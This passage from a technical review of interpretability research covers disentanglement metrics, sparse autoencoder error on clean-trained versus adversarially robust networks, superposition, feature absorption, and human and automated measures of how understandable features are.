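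Adding units can raise disentanglement scores without making any unit purer. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, linearly mixed units scored about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor and about 0.80 with 10. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) calculates a simplified case in which the expected score rises from 30.7% with 3 units to 99.9% with 1,000, without real disentanglement. With surplus units, a decoder can read each factor in many ways, and a decoder that favours few inputs can use different units for different factors.

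This problem affects a comparison between clean-trained and robust networks of the same design less, but interpreting the absolute scores would still require a baseline. Joshi and colleagues advise also computing every score for random activations unrelated to the data. A layer with random weights would be a stricter control, because its activations depend on the image.

### Data without known factors

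Eastwood and Williams limit their framework to synthetic data because photographs and ordinary text rarely come with a complete list of their causes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) works around this problem for language models by generating sentences from a grammar, so each of the 382,459 training sentences has a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The paper scores the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and the features that sparse autoencoders extract from those activations, using importances from classifiers rather than a lasso.

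The autoencoder features had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low completeness. Most features responded to one property, but each property was spread over many features. A decoder's accuracy generally stopped improving after about 10 features.

Mueller and colleagues then raised the feature most correlated with each property and measured how the model's final layer changed. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the unintended changes added up to roughly four times the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other values, such as past tense or science, so each was typically about half as large as the intended change. A high disentanglement score showed which property a feature accompanied, but changing the feature could still affect other properties.

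### Raw pixels as the target

Treating each pixel value as a factor would avoid the need for known causes, but the wrong layers would then score well on disentanglement. A layer that copied each pixel value into its own unit would score perfectly on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness without having learned anything about the images.

A pure feature would score poorly if the factors were pixel values. If a unit contributes equally to all 363 values in a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, its disentanglement with respect to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is 1 − log 363 / log 3072, or 0.27, even if the patch corresponds to exactly one cause. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, which makes the choice of units unstable.

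Allen-Zhu and Li's test avoids these perverse results because it counts the atoms used for a whole image. In this framework's terms, its error resembles informativeness, and its sparsity level is closest to completeness, since both depend on how many parts a target requires. The test has no counterpart to disentanglement, which requires a row of importances showing how strongly one unit is tied to each possible cause. Pixels can't be used to build that row, because a cause such as a car affects many pixels and a pixel can belong to many causes.

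A test that reconstructs images can measure purity in this sense only if the experimenter knows the causes z behind each image as well as its pixels. The artificial-data experiment proposed earlier would supply those causes, and a regression from activations to z could then give each layer a disentanglement score alongside its sparsity-error curve.

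## Sparse autoencoders on standard and robust networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from the network's activations alone, so it doesn't require a list of known factors. To compare a clean-trained network (usually called "standard" in this literature) with a robust one, researchers record activations from the same layer in both. They then train a separate SAE of the same size and sparsity on each set and measure how well it reconstructs held-out activations.

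### The equations and two kinds of sparsity

For an activation vector a, the SAE computes a code y and a reconstruction â:

y = ReLU(W_enc a + b)
â = W_dec y = y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + … + y_D d_D

The columns d₁ to d_D of W_dec are the atoms, and there are usually several times as many of them as the layer has units. With an L1 penalty, training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖y‖₁

over many inputs. This is the lasso objective applied to a learned dictionary and encoder.

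A TopK SAE minimises ‖a − â‖² alone and enforces sparsity through the encoder, which keeps only the k largest entries:

y = TopK(W_enc a + b)

Because k is the same for both networks, their errors can be compared directly, without the sweep over λ that an L1 penalty requires.

The drawback of TopK is that it gives a simple input as many atoms as a complicated one. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch. With 100 inputs and k = 32, it keeps the 3,200 largest entries across the batch, an average of 32 per input.

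### Why lower error suggests less superposition

Gorton and Lewis give three reasons why superposition should raise an SAE's error. A layer with more superposition has more features for a dictionary of fixed size to cover. More of them will also be active on any one input. When many directions overlap, the SAE sometimes represents one strong feature as several others, or leaves out weak ones.

For a fixed k, an SAE's reconstruction error depends on how many features are active. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of 40 equally strong features at right angles, and the SAE has learned every direction perfectly. With k = 32, it must leave out eight features, or 20% of the vector's squared length. If only 34 features were active, it would leave out two, or about 6%.

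However, this example contains no superposition. A layer with 512 units could hold 100 features at right angles to one another, with 40 of them active at once. Error at fixed sparsity depends on how many features are active, whether or not their directions overlap. Using it to measure superposition therefore assumes that the number of active features and the amount of superposition rise and fall together.

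The error is also a poor measure of purity in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense. If the units are linear and the input is x = Mz, with true causes M and true code z, the activations are

a = Wᵀx = (WᵀM)z

The columns of WᵀM form a dictionary in which the activation vector has the code z. This holds whether the weight vectors in W are pure or contaminated, because contamination changes the directions in activation space but not the number of active causes. An SAE can learn the changed directions. Contamination could still raise the SAE's error by making the directions overlap more, or through the units' ReLU, which cuts off only some responses. But a lower error for a robust network doesn't directly confirm that its weight vectors have become purer.

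*From superposition to sparse codes* describes when sparse coding should recover the true factors behind a layer's activations. The activations must be a linear function of the factors, and only a few factors may be active at once. If at most K of n factors are active, the number of units in the layer must exceed a constant times K ln(n/K). For 12,288 factors with 32 active, K ln(n/K) is about 190, so a layer of 768 units would satisfy the condition if the constant were below 4.

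Real networks may not meet these conditions. The theorem that supports linearity assumes as many units as factors, which excludes the kind of superposition SAEs are meant to undo. It also assumes that the network fully minimises the ordinary classification loss, while a robust network minimises the loss on perturbed inputs.

An SAE may fail to recover the sparse codes even when recovery is possible in principle. *From superposition to sparse codes* cites a proof that an SAE's simple encoder cannot recover them optimally. Encoders with an extra layer do better. Part of an SAE's error therefore comes from the encoder, and that part may be larger for a network whose features overlap more.

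### Toy networks and ImageNet classifiers

Gorton and Lewis began with toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They could calculate superposition in these networks from the weights. Each represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of all squared weights is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing that sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

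They trained 30 such networks, varying the share of inputs on which the features were active from 10% to 100%. As in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, networks with rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs, with the two features in each pair sharing a direction.

Gorton and Lewis next trained networks on an equal mixture of unaltered and attacked inputs. This training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity of the data. They closely examined one clean-trained and one robust network, and found that the average interference between features was about twice as high in the clean-trained one. Robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters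 as well as their number.

Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so the paper uses SAE error as a substitute for measuring feature purity directly. It compares ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks with a total size of up to 0, 1, 3 or 5, where 0 means ordinary training. The SAEs were trained on the output of each of the four main stages, with eight times as many atoms as channels. At k = 8, 16 and 32, the more robust networks consistently had lower errors, though the paper shows the gaps only as curves.

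Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what other change in a network would lower SAE error independently of superposition. They add that their theory predicted the result in advance. They could not test the opposite direction, from superposition to vulnerability, because no method exists for changing superposition directly in a real network.

They also counted the atoms that adversarial images activate. In the last stage, unaltered images activated 126 atoms on average, images altered by a weaker, one-step attack activated 128, and images attacked in several steps activated 351. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But attacked images also produce activations unlike those of ordinary images, and an SAE trained only on ordinary activations may need more atoms to reconstruct them. *From superposition to sparse codes*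 lists the behaviour of sparse coding on such shifted inputs as an open question.

### Fewer features or cleaner ones

Adversarial training could reduce superposition by making a network store fewer features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 units. Thirty features were strong, with values multiplied by 6.0. The other 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2, and represented "non-robust" features, which are useful on ordinary inputs but easy for an attacker to alter.

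At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop the 70 weak features and no others. Clean training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels. The robust network therefore had to fit only 30 features into 20 dimensions, instead of all 100.

The design makes this outcome likely. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length. At the highest sparsity level that is roughly 0.9, while an active weak feature has a value of at most 0.2, so the attack is several times larger than needed to erase or create any weak feature. Dropping the weak features also adds little to the loss, since an error in one counts about 900 times less than a proportional error in a strong one. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from a range in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that removing features can reduce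 superposition, but not that this happens in real networks, which Elimadi leaves to future work.

This mechanism differs from feature purification, in which a robust network keeps its features and loses only the dense mixtures. In Elimadi's toy network, whole features disappear, and the remaining features need not become purer. SAE error could fall in either case, so a drop in error can't be used to tell the two mechanisms apart.

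### A controlled test in a language model

Networks that differ in robustness often differ in other ways too, such as accuracy. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, controlled for more of these differences by starting from one copy of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and continuing its training in seven ways. All seven versions trained on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. One received ordinary training, and the other six also trained against attacks that shift the vectors representing the tokens.

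All seven versions remained equally good at indirect object identification, such as completing "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna" rather than "Tom". Each version preferred the right name in at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts. Adversarial training did reduce performance on a second task, predicting a later year, where the most robust version scored 0.44 and the clean-trained one 0.67.

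Elimadi then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 atoms, of which 32 were active on average, to reconstruct the residual stream at the input to block 8. The residual stream is the vector of 768 numbers that each block of the model takes as input and adds to. Over three SAE training runs with different random seeds, the mean squared error was 2.65% lower for the most robust version of the model (1.1293) than for the clean-trained one (1.1601). The highest error for the robust version was well below the lowest for the clean-trained one.

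The three seeds rule out luck in training the SAEs, but Elimadi did not measure how much the error would vary between repeated training runs of the language model itself. The other adversarially trained versions provide some reassurance, because all of them had lower errors than the clean-trained one. The table gives the attack radius as a fraction of the average length of a token's vector. Its errors differ slightly from those above because the SAEs used a fixed threshold instead of the batch rule.

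| Attack radius | Weight of attacked loss in training | Rise in loss under attack | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.642 | 1.1528 |
| 0.050 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.1315 |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.1277 |
| 0.100 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.1242 |
| 0.050 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.1432 |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.1301 |
| 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.1260 |

Among the robust versions, SAE error did not consistently fall as robustness rose. At each attack radius, giving the attacked loss more weight made the model more robust but raised the SAE error. The two versions with almost identical robustness (0.495 and 0.494) differ in SAE error by 0.019, about 70% of the gap in SAE error between the clean-trained version and the most robust one.

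The average number of atoms active at the relevant positions in the name task followed robustness more closely. It fell from 1,601 in the clean-trained version to 1,182 in the most robust one, without rising at any step.

Elimadi mainly asked whether a model's computation is easier to trace when its activations are easier to rebuild. The experiment treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 156 components with 32,491 connections and ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the name task. It kept only the highest-ranked connections and replaced the signals on the rest with those from a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that remains, with 0 corresponding to the fully swapped prompt. The table gives the number of connections at which each version first reached a given faithfulness.

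| Version | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Most robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version needed far fewer connections to reach high faithfulness, but no fewer to reach 85% or below. Elimadi does not count a set of connections with less than 85% faithfulness as a circuit, meaning a part of the network that performs the task by itself. Adversarially trained versions also needed fewer connections to reach 90% and 95% faithfulness throughout the series of seven, and in a second pair of models trained on different text.

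The eightfold advantage at 95% faithfulness is less certain than it looks. The robust version's faithfulness reached 0.97 with 2,000 connections, fell to 0.92 with 4,000 and rose to 0.98 with 8,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95% at every larger circuit size, the robust version would need 8,000 connections and the advantage would be twofold. The drop does not affect the fourfold advantage at 90%. Both results come from a single set of 200 prompts and widely spaced circuit sizes.

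### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs to count features instead of measuring error. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and calculated each atom's share of the total activity in the codes for S inputs:

p_i = Σₛ |y_{i,s}| / Σⱼ Σₛ |y_{j,s}|

They then converted the entropy of these shares into a number of effective features F, and divided it by the number of units N:

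H(p) = −Σᵢ p_i ln p_i
F = e^H(p)
ψ = F/N

If four atoms have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker atoms count for less. In a layer of two units, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues define any ψ above 1 as superposition. In toy networks that compressed 20 features into five units, F calculated from SAE codes correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

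If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce F everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this with networks of many widths, on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing and on CIFAR-10, and found that adversarial training sometimes reduced F and sometimes increased it.

How adversarial training changed the number of effective features depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. Adversarial training raised the number when networks had to distinguish only two classes, in some cases doubling it, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten classes. The reductions were greater for clothing than for digits, which are easier to classify.

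Capacity, meaning a network's width, had the opposite effect. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units or eight filters lost features however many classes they had to distinguish. Those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, but must give some up if it doesn't.

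In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half and increased it in the deep layers up to fourfold. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. Some results do not fit their account. In some cases, mild adversarial training raised the count, but stronger training lowered it below its starting point.

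These findings appear to conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis, who found lower SAE errors in robust versions of the same architecture. The difference in tasks could explain this. ImageNet classifiers usually distinguish 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 classifiers ten, so a ResNet-18 may have enough capacity for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. Measuring SAE error in networks trained on different numbers of ImageNet classes would test this explanation.

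The two measures can also disagree about one network, because F describes the whole dataset and error at fixed sparsity describes single inputs. Suppose a layer has ten orthogonal features, and each input activates one of them, with each feature active equally often. F is 10, and an SAE with k = 1 makes no error. Another layer has two orthogonal features, both active on every input with equal strength. F is 2, but an SAE with k = 1 and these features as its atoms loses half of each vector's squared length. If adversarial training turned the second layer into the first, the number of effective features would rise fivefold while the SAE error fell.

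### Scale and variance

SAE error depends on the length of the vectors being rebuilt, as does the error on perturbations in the lasso test. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, warned that the raw loss is therefore not useful for comparing models, or even layers. They looked for better measures by running sparse coding on artificial activations with a known number of active features.

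Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the number of active features. A better estimate came from a normalised loss, which divides the sparse coding objective by λ times the average size of the largest coefficient. For example, if a reconstruction is perfect and uses five coefficients of equal size c, the objective is 5λc and the normalised loss is 5. In the tests, the normalised loss followed the true number up to about 20 active features and then levelled off.

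Deng and colleagues also warn that the measures of sparsity may become less accurate under strong superposition, when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the activations then start to look like Gaussian noise.

Later studies deal with scale in different ways. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations with each network's own mean and standard deviation. Elimadi rescaled each token's vector to the same length for the SAE, but measured the main error after restoring the original length, so if the robust model's activations were 1.3% smaller, that alone would lower the squared error by about 2.65%.

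Scale is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the robust model also had the lower training loss on the rescaled vectors. The difference was larger there, at about 12%.

The scale of the activations can also affect the number of effective features, because an L1 penalty is relatively weaker when activations are large. Bereska and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for all the networks in their adversarial experiments. In a separate test on an artificial task, they found that as the dictionary grew, the count stayed stable with λ = 0.1 but kept rising with λ = 0.01, because the SAE split single features into several. If adversarial training enlarges the activations in deep layers, and this isn't corrected before the SAE is trained, some of the fourfold gain could come from the penalty being too weak.

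Correcting for overall scale does not remove differences in how the variance is spread across directions. If a layer's activations vary mainly along a few directions, a few atoms can reconstruct them well, whatever those atoms mean. Gorton and Lewis had no candidate for this kind of alternative explanation.

Elimadi measured the variance along each principal direction of the residual stream and found that the i-th largest variance was roughly proportional to i^−α. At the layer with the SAEs, α was 0.807 in the clean-trained model and 0.838 in the most robust one, so the robust model's variance was more concentrated. Elimadi treats this as independent support for the SAE result because the calculation involves no SAE. But a more concentrated spectrum could also cause the robust model's lower SAE error without any change in superposition.

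A simplified calculation shows that a small change in α could have an effect as large as the 2.65% difference in SAE error. Suppose both spectra followed the power law over all 768 directions and had the same total variance. The 32 largest components would leave out 61% of the variance in the clean-trained model and 58% in the robust one, a relative reduction of about 4%. These numbers do not predict the SAE's error, because the real spectra have a few much larger directions at the top and an SAE can choose different atoms for each input.

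One could test this by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as each model's activations. These vectors would have the same spectrum as the activations but no sparse features. If the SAEs still had a lower error on the vectors matched to the robust model, the spectrum would account for at least part of the original gap.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

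An SAE can reach a low error even on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models' activations.

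The SAEs often did far worse in a control that kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's vector. Much of what makes activations easy to rebuild therefore seems to come from the text. Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons. Text may already consist of sparse, overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves, or random layers may make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues use small artificial examples to show that both are plausible, but do not decide between them.

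The atoms did differ in a way that reconstruction error did not reveal. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

A dictionary does not have to be fully learned either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. When the reconstructions replaced a language model's activations, the frozen versions disturbed its predictions only modestly more than the trained ones did. A version that allowed small adjustments to the decoder's atoms closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Coates and Ng's results with random atoms suggest the same.

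These results are consistent with the finding that robust networks have lower SAE errors. Two trained networks can differ even if a random one would score about as well as either, and comparing them with the same type of SAE still gives some information about their activations. But a lower error is weak evidence about learned features without the error for the same architecture with random weights.

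Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Elimadi reports such a baseline. The scale of the random weights would matter, because Heap and colleagues found that random models resembled the trained models more closely with weights at the trained scale than with the actual starting weights. A suitable control would therefore use two random networks, one matching the weight scale of the clean-trained network and the other matching that of the robust network. If SAEs also had a lower error on the second, at least part of the robust network's advantage would come from the scale of its weights rather than its learned features.

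## Whether sparse features are features people can understand

An L1 penalty on coefficients can favor one atom that mixes two causes over a separate atom for each. Suppose causes A and B always appear together with equal strength, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with separate atoms for A and B reconstructs A + B with two coefficients of 1, which gives an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with the merged atom (A + B)/√2 needs one coefficient of √2, which gives an L1 norm of about 1.41. Both reconstructions can be perfect, so the lasso objective is lower for the merged atom at any penalty weak enough to keep that atom in the code.

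If some images contain only one of the two causes, the outcome depends on how many do. Scaled to length 1, the atoms of the mixed dictionary from the earlier example are (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. An image with a single cause has a sparsity penalty of 1 in the pure dictionary and 1.41 in the mixed one. If a share p of the images contains both causes and the rest contain one, the average penalties are 1 + p and 1.41, so the mixed dictionary has the lower penalty once p exceeds 41%. If there is room for a third atom, adding the merged atom (A + B)/√2 to A and B lowers the average penalty whenever some images contain both causes.

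Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 penalty could lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this with a small network that compressed four features into two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and each input combined one feature from each pair. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the combinations, such as "green circle", instead of the separate colours and shapes.

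When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, more of the SAEs found the true features, but many still did not. By the arithmetic above, the pure atoms would then have the lower penalty (1.25 against 1.41), so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Training may also settle on a dictionary that does not minimise the penalty. The problem should shrink when there are many possible combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 pairs out of 20 features, and the post predicts that SAEs will recover the separate features when each pair is rare.

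More sparsity can also help. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an SAE with too few atoms for its data. In that data, one feature was active on 20% of the inputs that contained a second feature and on 10% of the rest. With a weak L1 penalty, the SAE learned an atom that mixed the two features, but a penalty 100 times as strong produced a pure atom. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that used 11 atoms per input learned the features exactly, but it learned mixtures when it used too few or too many. For a real network, nobody knows the correct number of active atoms.

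A merged feature may still be easy to understand, even though it isn't pure. If nearly every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a person could easily name a feature "cow on grass" and predict when it will be active. But the name would fail for a cow on a beach, and it would not show whether the animal or the background had influenced the network's answer.

### Feature absorption

The same saving occurs when one feature always implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its atom for "short" and leave the general atom inactive on that word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this "feature absorption".

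They reproduced it with four artificial features at right angles. When the features were independent, an SAE with four atoms recovered all of them. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 (present in 5% of inputs) appeared only with feature 0 (present in 25%). The atom for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of both features, and the atom for feature 0 stayed inactive whenever feature 1 was present. This lowers the average L1 penalty for these two features from 0.30 to 0.27 without making the reconstruction less accurate.

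The atom for feature 0 still pointed in exactly the right direction, so it was perfectly pure by that measure. But it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature, which comparing directions alone would not reveal.

The documented case in a real model comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, in an SAE with about 16,000 atoms, of which 59 are active on average. Atom 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it activates on, is 0.81. It is inactive on the word "short", where atom 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead.

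Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S". Atom 1085, the "short" atom, has a cosine of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of atom 6510's. But it is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the direction. Setting atom 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other atom. After they subtracted the "starts with S" part of atom 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information stored in this atom.

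Someone who looked only at the words that activate atom 6510 most strongly would call it a "starts with S" feature and not notice the gap. To count such gaps, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the linear classifier detected but the SAE's first-letter atoms missed. They counted a word only if a single other atom, containing some of the letter's direction, clearly dominated the model's spelling. This excludes cases where several atoms contribute, so it probably underestimates absorption.

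Absorption occurred in every SAE tested on a language model, and it was more frequent in SAEs with more atoms and sparser codes. A sparser code can thus be harder to interpret correctly. Later work treats absorption as a standard test. *SAEBench* (2025) includes it in a set of SAE benchmarks, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

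Absorption is a more limited problem for Allen-Zhu and Li's test. They trained their filters to classify images, with no penalty on the codes, so the training didn't directly encourage merging. But if the filters did contain merged causes, these would improve the filters' results on the lasso test.

### Asking people what features represent

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understand the features of six vision transformers, a type of image network. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were general-purpose models. An SAE extracted features from each model's last layer, always with 38 active atoms per image patch.

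For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps of where the feature was active. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The score, called localizability, compares the heatmap value at that point with the rest of the heatmap. A click on a point with average activation scores 50, and a click on the peak scores 100.

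Another group of participants described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is how well a description matched the photographs according to CLIP, a model that can compare images with text. Chance plausibility is 0.19. CLIP is also one of the six models tested, but six alternative image-and-text models gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions were, as measured by a language model. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

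| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All the models except ViT-S had dictionaries of 7,680 atoms, so they had the same sparsity level, 0.5%. Their localizability still ranged from 71 to 86. Sparsity level alone cannot explain that range, although the SAEs may have differed in how accurately they reconstructed the activations.

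People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though these came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A feature can therefore seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it, which is a reason to be cautious about any judgement made by looking at pictures.

The best predictor was a different kind of sparsity: how small a part of the image a feature responds to. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer score:

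H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

Here x lists the heatmap's n pixel values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels are equally active and 1 if only one pixel is active. On a heatmap of 100 pixels, a feature equally active on 25 pixels scores 0.56, and one equally active on 4 scores 0.89. Across the six models, the average score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

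The lasso test measures how many atoms it takes to reconstruct an image, while this score measures how much of an image an atom covers. A dictionary can do well on one and badly on the other. Six models is also a small sample. In addition, a compact heatmap may make it easier to guess a feature's location or name even if the feature mixes several causes.

Models whose features grouped objects into broad categories, as people do, were also easier to interpret, with correlations of about 0.85 on one of two datasets. Accuracy at classifying or segmenting images had no significant correlation with interpretability. Purity does not depend on human categories, so a feature could exactly match one cause in the data that people have no concept for, which would make it hard to describe.

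Human studies need controls as much as reconstruction does. In an older type of test, participants saw images that activate a unit and then chose which of two new images also activated it. Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples with images that activated the unit only moderately. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in an earlier study, 83% to 80%, but subtracting each network's baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

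### Scores computed without people

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, proposed a score that needs neither participants nor labels. An atom's score is the average similarity between images that activate it, taken over many pairs. The similarity of two images is the number of atoms active on both divided by the number active on either. If atoms 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and 1, 2, 3 and 5 on the other, the similarity is 3/5. This relies on the assumption that an atom with one meaning is active on images with much else in common.

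SAEs with 10, 32 or 64 active atoms were trained on activations from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, a model that connects images and text. TopK SAEs scored clearly higher with 10 active atoms than with 32 or 64. BatchTopK scores were lower and closer together.

Part of the advantage with 10 active atoms per image comes from the formula. Both images in a pair activate the atom under study, so they always share at least one atom. If they share no others, the similarity is 1/19 (0.053) with 10 active atoms per image and 1/127 (0.008) with 64. This difference is large compared with typical scores. One of their SAEs, a BatchTopK version with 32 active atoms, averaged 0.084. They also discard activations below an atom's average before counting, which leaves fewer atoms per image and raises the minimum further.

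Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the score predicts how much an atom affects classification. They trained a classifier on each SAE's codes, removed the atom most important for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy fell more for SAEs with higher average scores, with correlations of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. But removing one of 10 active atoms removes a larger share of the code than removing one of 64, so the correlation could arise without any difference in purity.

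An atom that merged several features would also score high. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of an atom for bird wings that often occurs with beaks and feathers. An atom that combined all three would be active on images just as similar to each other. The score therefore measures how consistent an atom's context is, and that context may contain several things that activate the atom.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built sparsity into a language model instead of adding an SAE afterwards. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. In each of its main processing blocks, only the 8 most active of 8,192 units could pass on a signal. They compared it with ordinary (dense) models, which had no such limit.

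To compute the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reads the passages that most activate a unit and writes a description of the unit. Given 20 new passages, half of which activate the unit, it then uses only that description to predict which ones do. The score is its average accuracy over 100 randomly chosen units.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | |
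| Dense, 256 units per block | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same number of units as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss, and its margin above chance was about three and a half times as large. The comparison with equal numbers of units shows that capacity accounts for only a small part of the gain. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen units and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning or loud noises.

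This is the clearest evidence that sparsity can make features easier to describe, though it comes from small models trained with a single random seed. The score is also disputed. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which it agrees closely with human judgement, while *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves it out of an SAE evaluation because its reliability "has been questioned". Heap and colleagues report that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. The test also uses only 10 inactive passages per unit, so it could easily miss a rare gap like the one for "short".

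An SAE can rebuild activations well, at the right sparsity, from atoms that match the model's actual units poorly. Korznikov and colleagues showed this in a further experiment on the sparse model, whose units are known. They trained an SAE with the correct number of atoms, 8,192, and the correct number active, 8, to rebuild the output of one block. Its normalised error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a unit's true output direction and the closest atom was 0.465. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, reached an average cosine of 0.709.

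### Pictures of deep features

Allen-Zhu and Li's pictures, in which a deep unit changes from "car + mixtures" to "pure car", are the most intuitive evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret. Each picture shows the input that a search found to activate a unit most strongly, which may differ from what usually activates it.

For a single linear unit, the picture would be the weight vector. In the earlier example of a contaminated feature, the dense mixture made up 36% of that vector's squared length, but ordinary photographs hardly activate that part. A person looking at the photographs that most activate the unit might therefore see only cars, both before and after adversarial training. The tangled picture is good evidence of contamination, but it makes the unit look more confusing than it would be in normal use.

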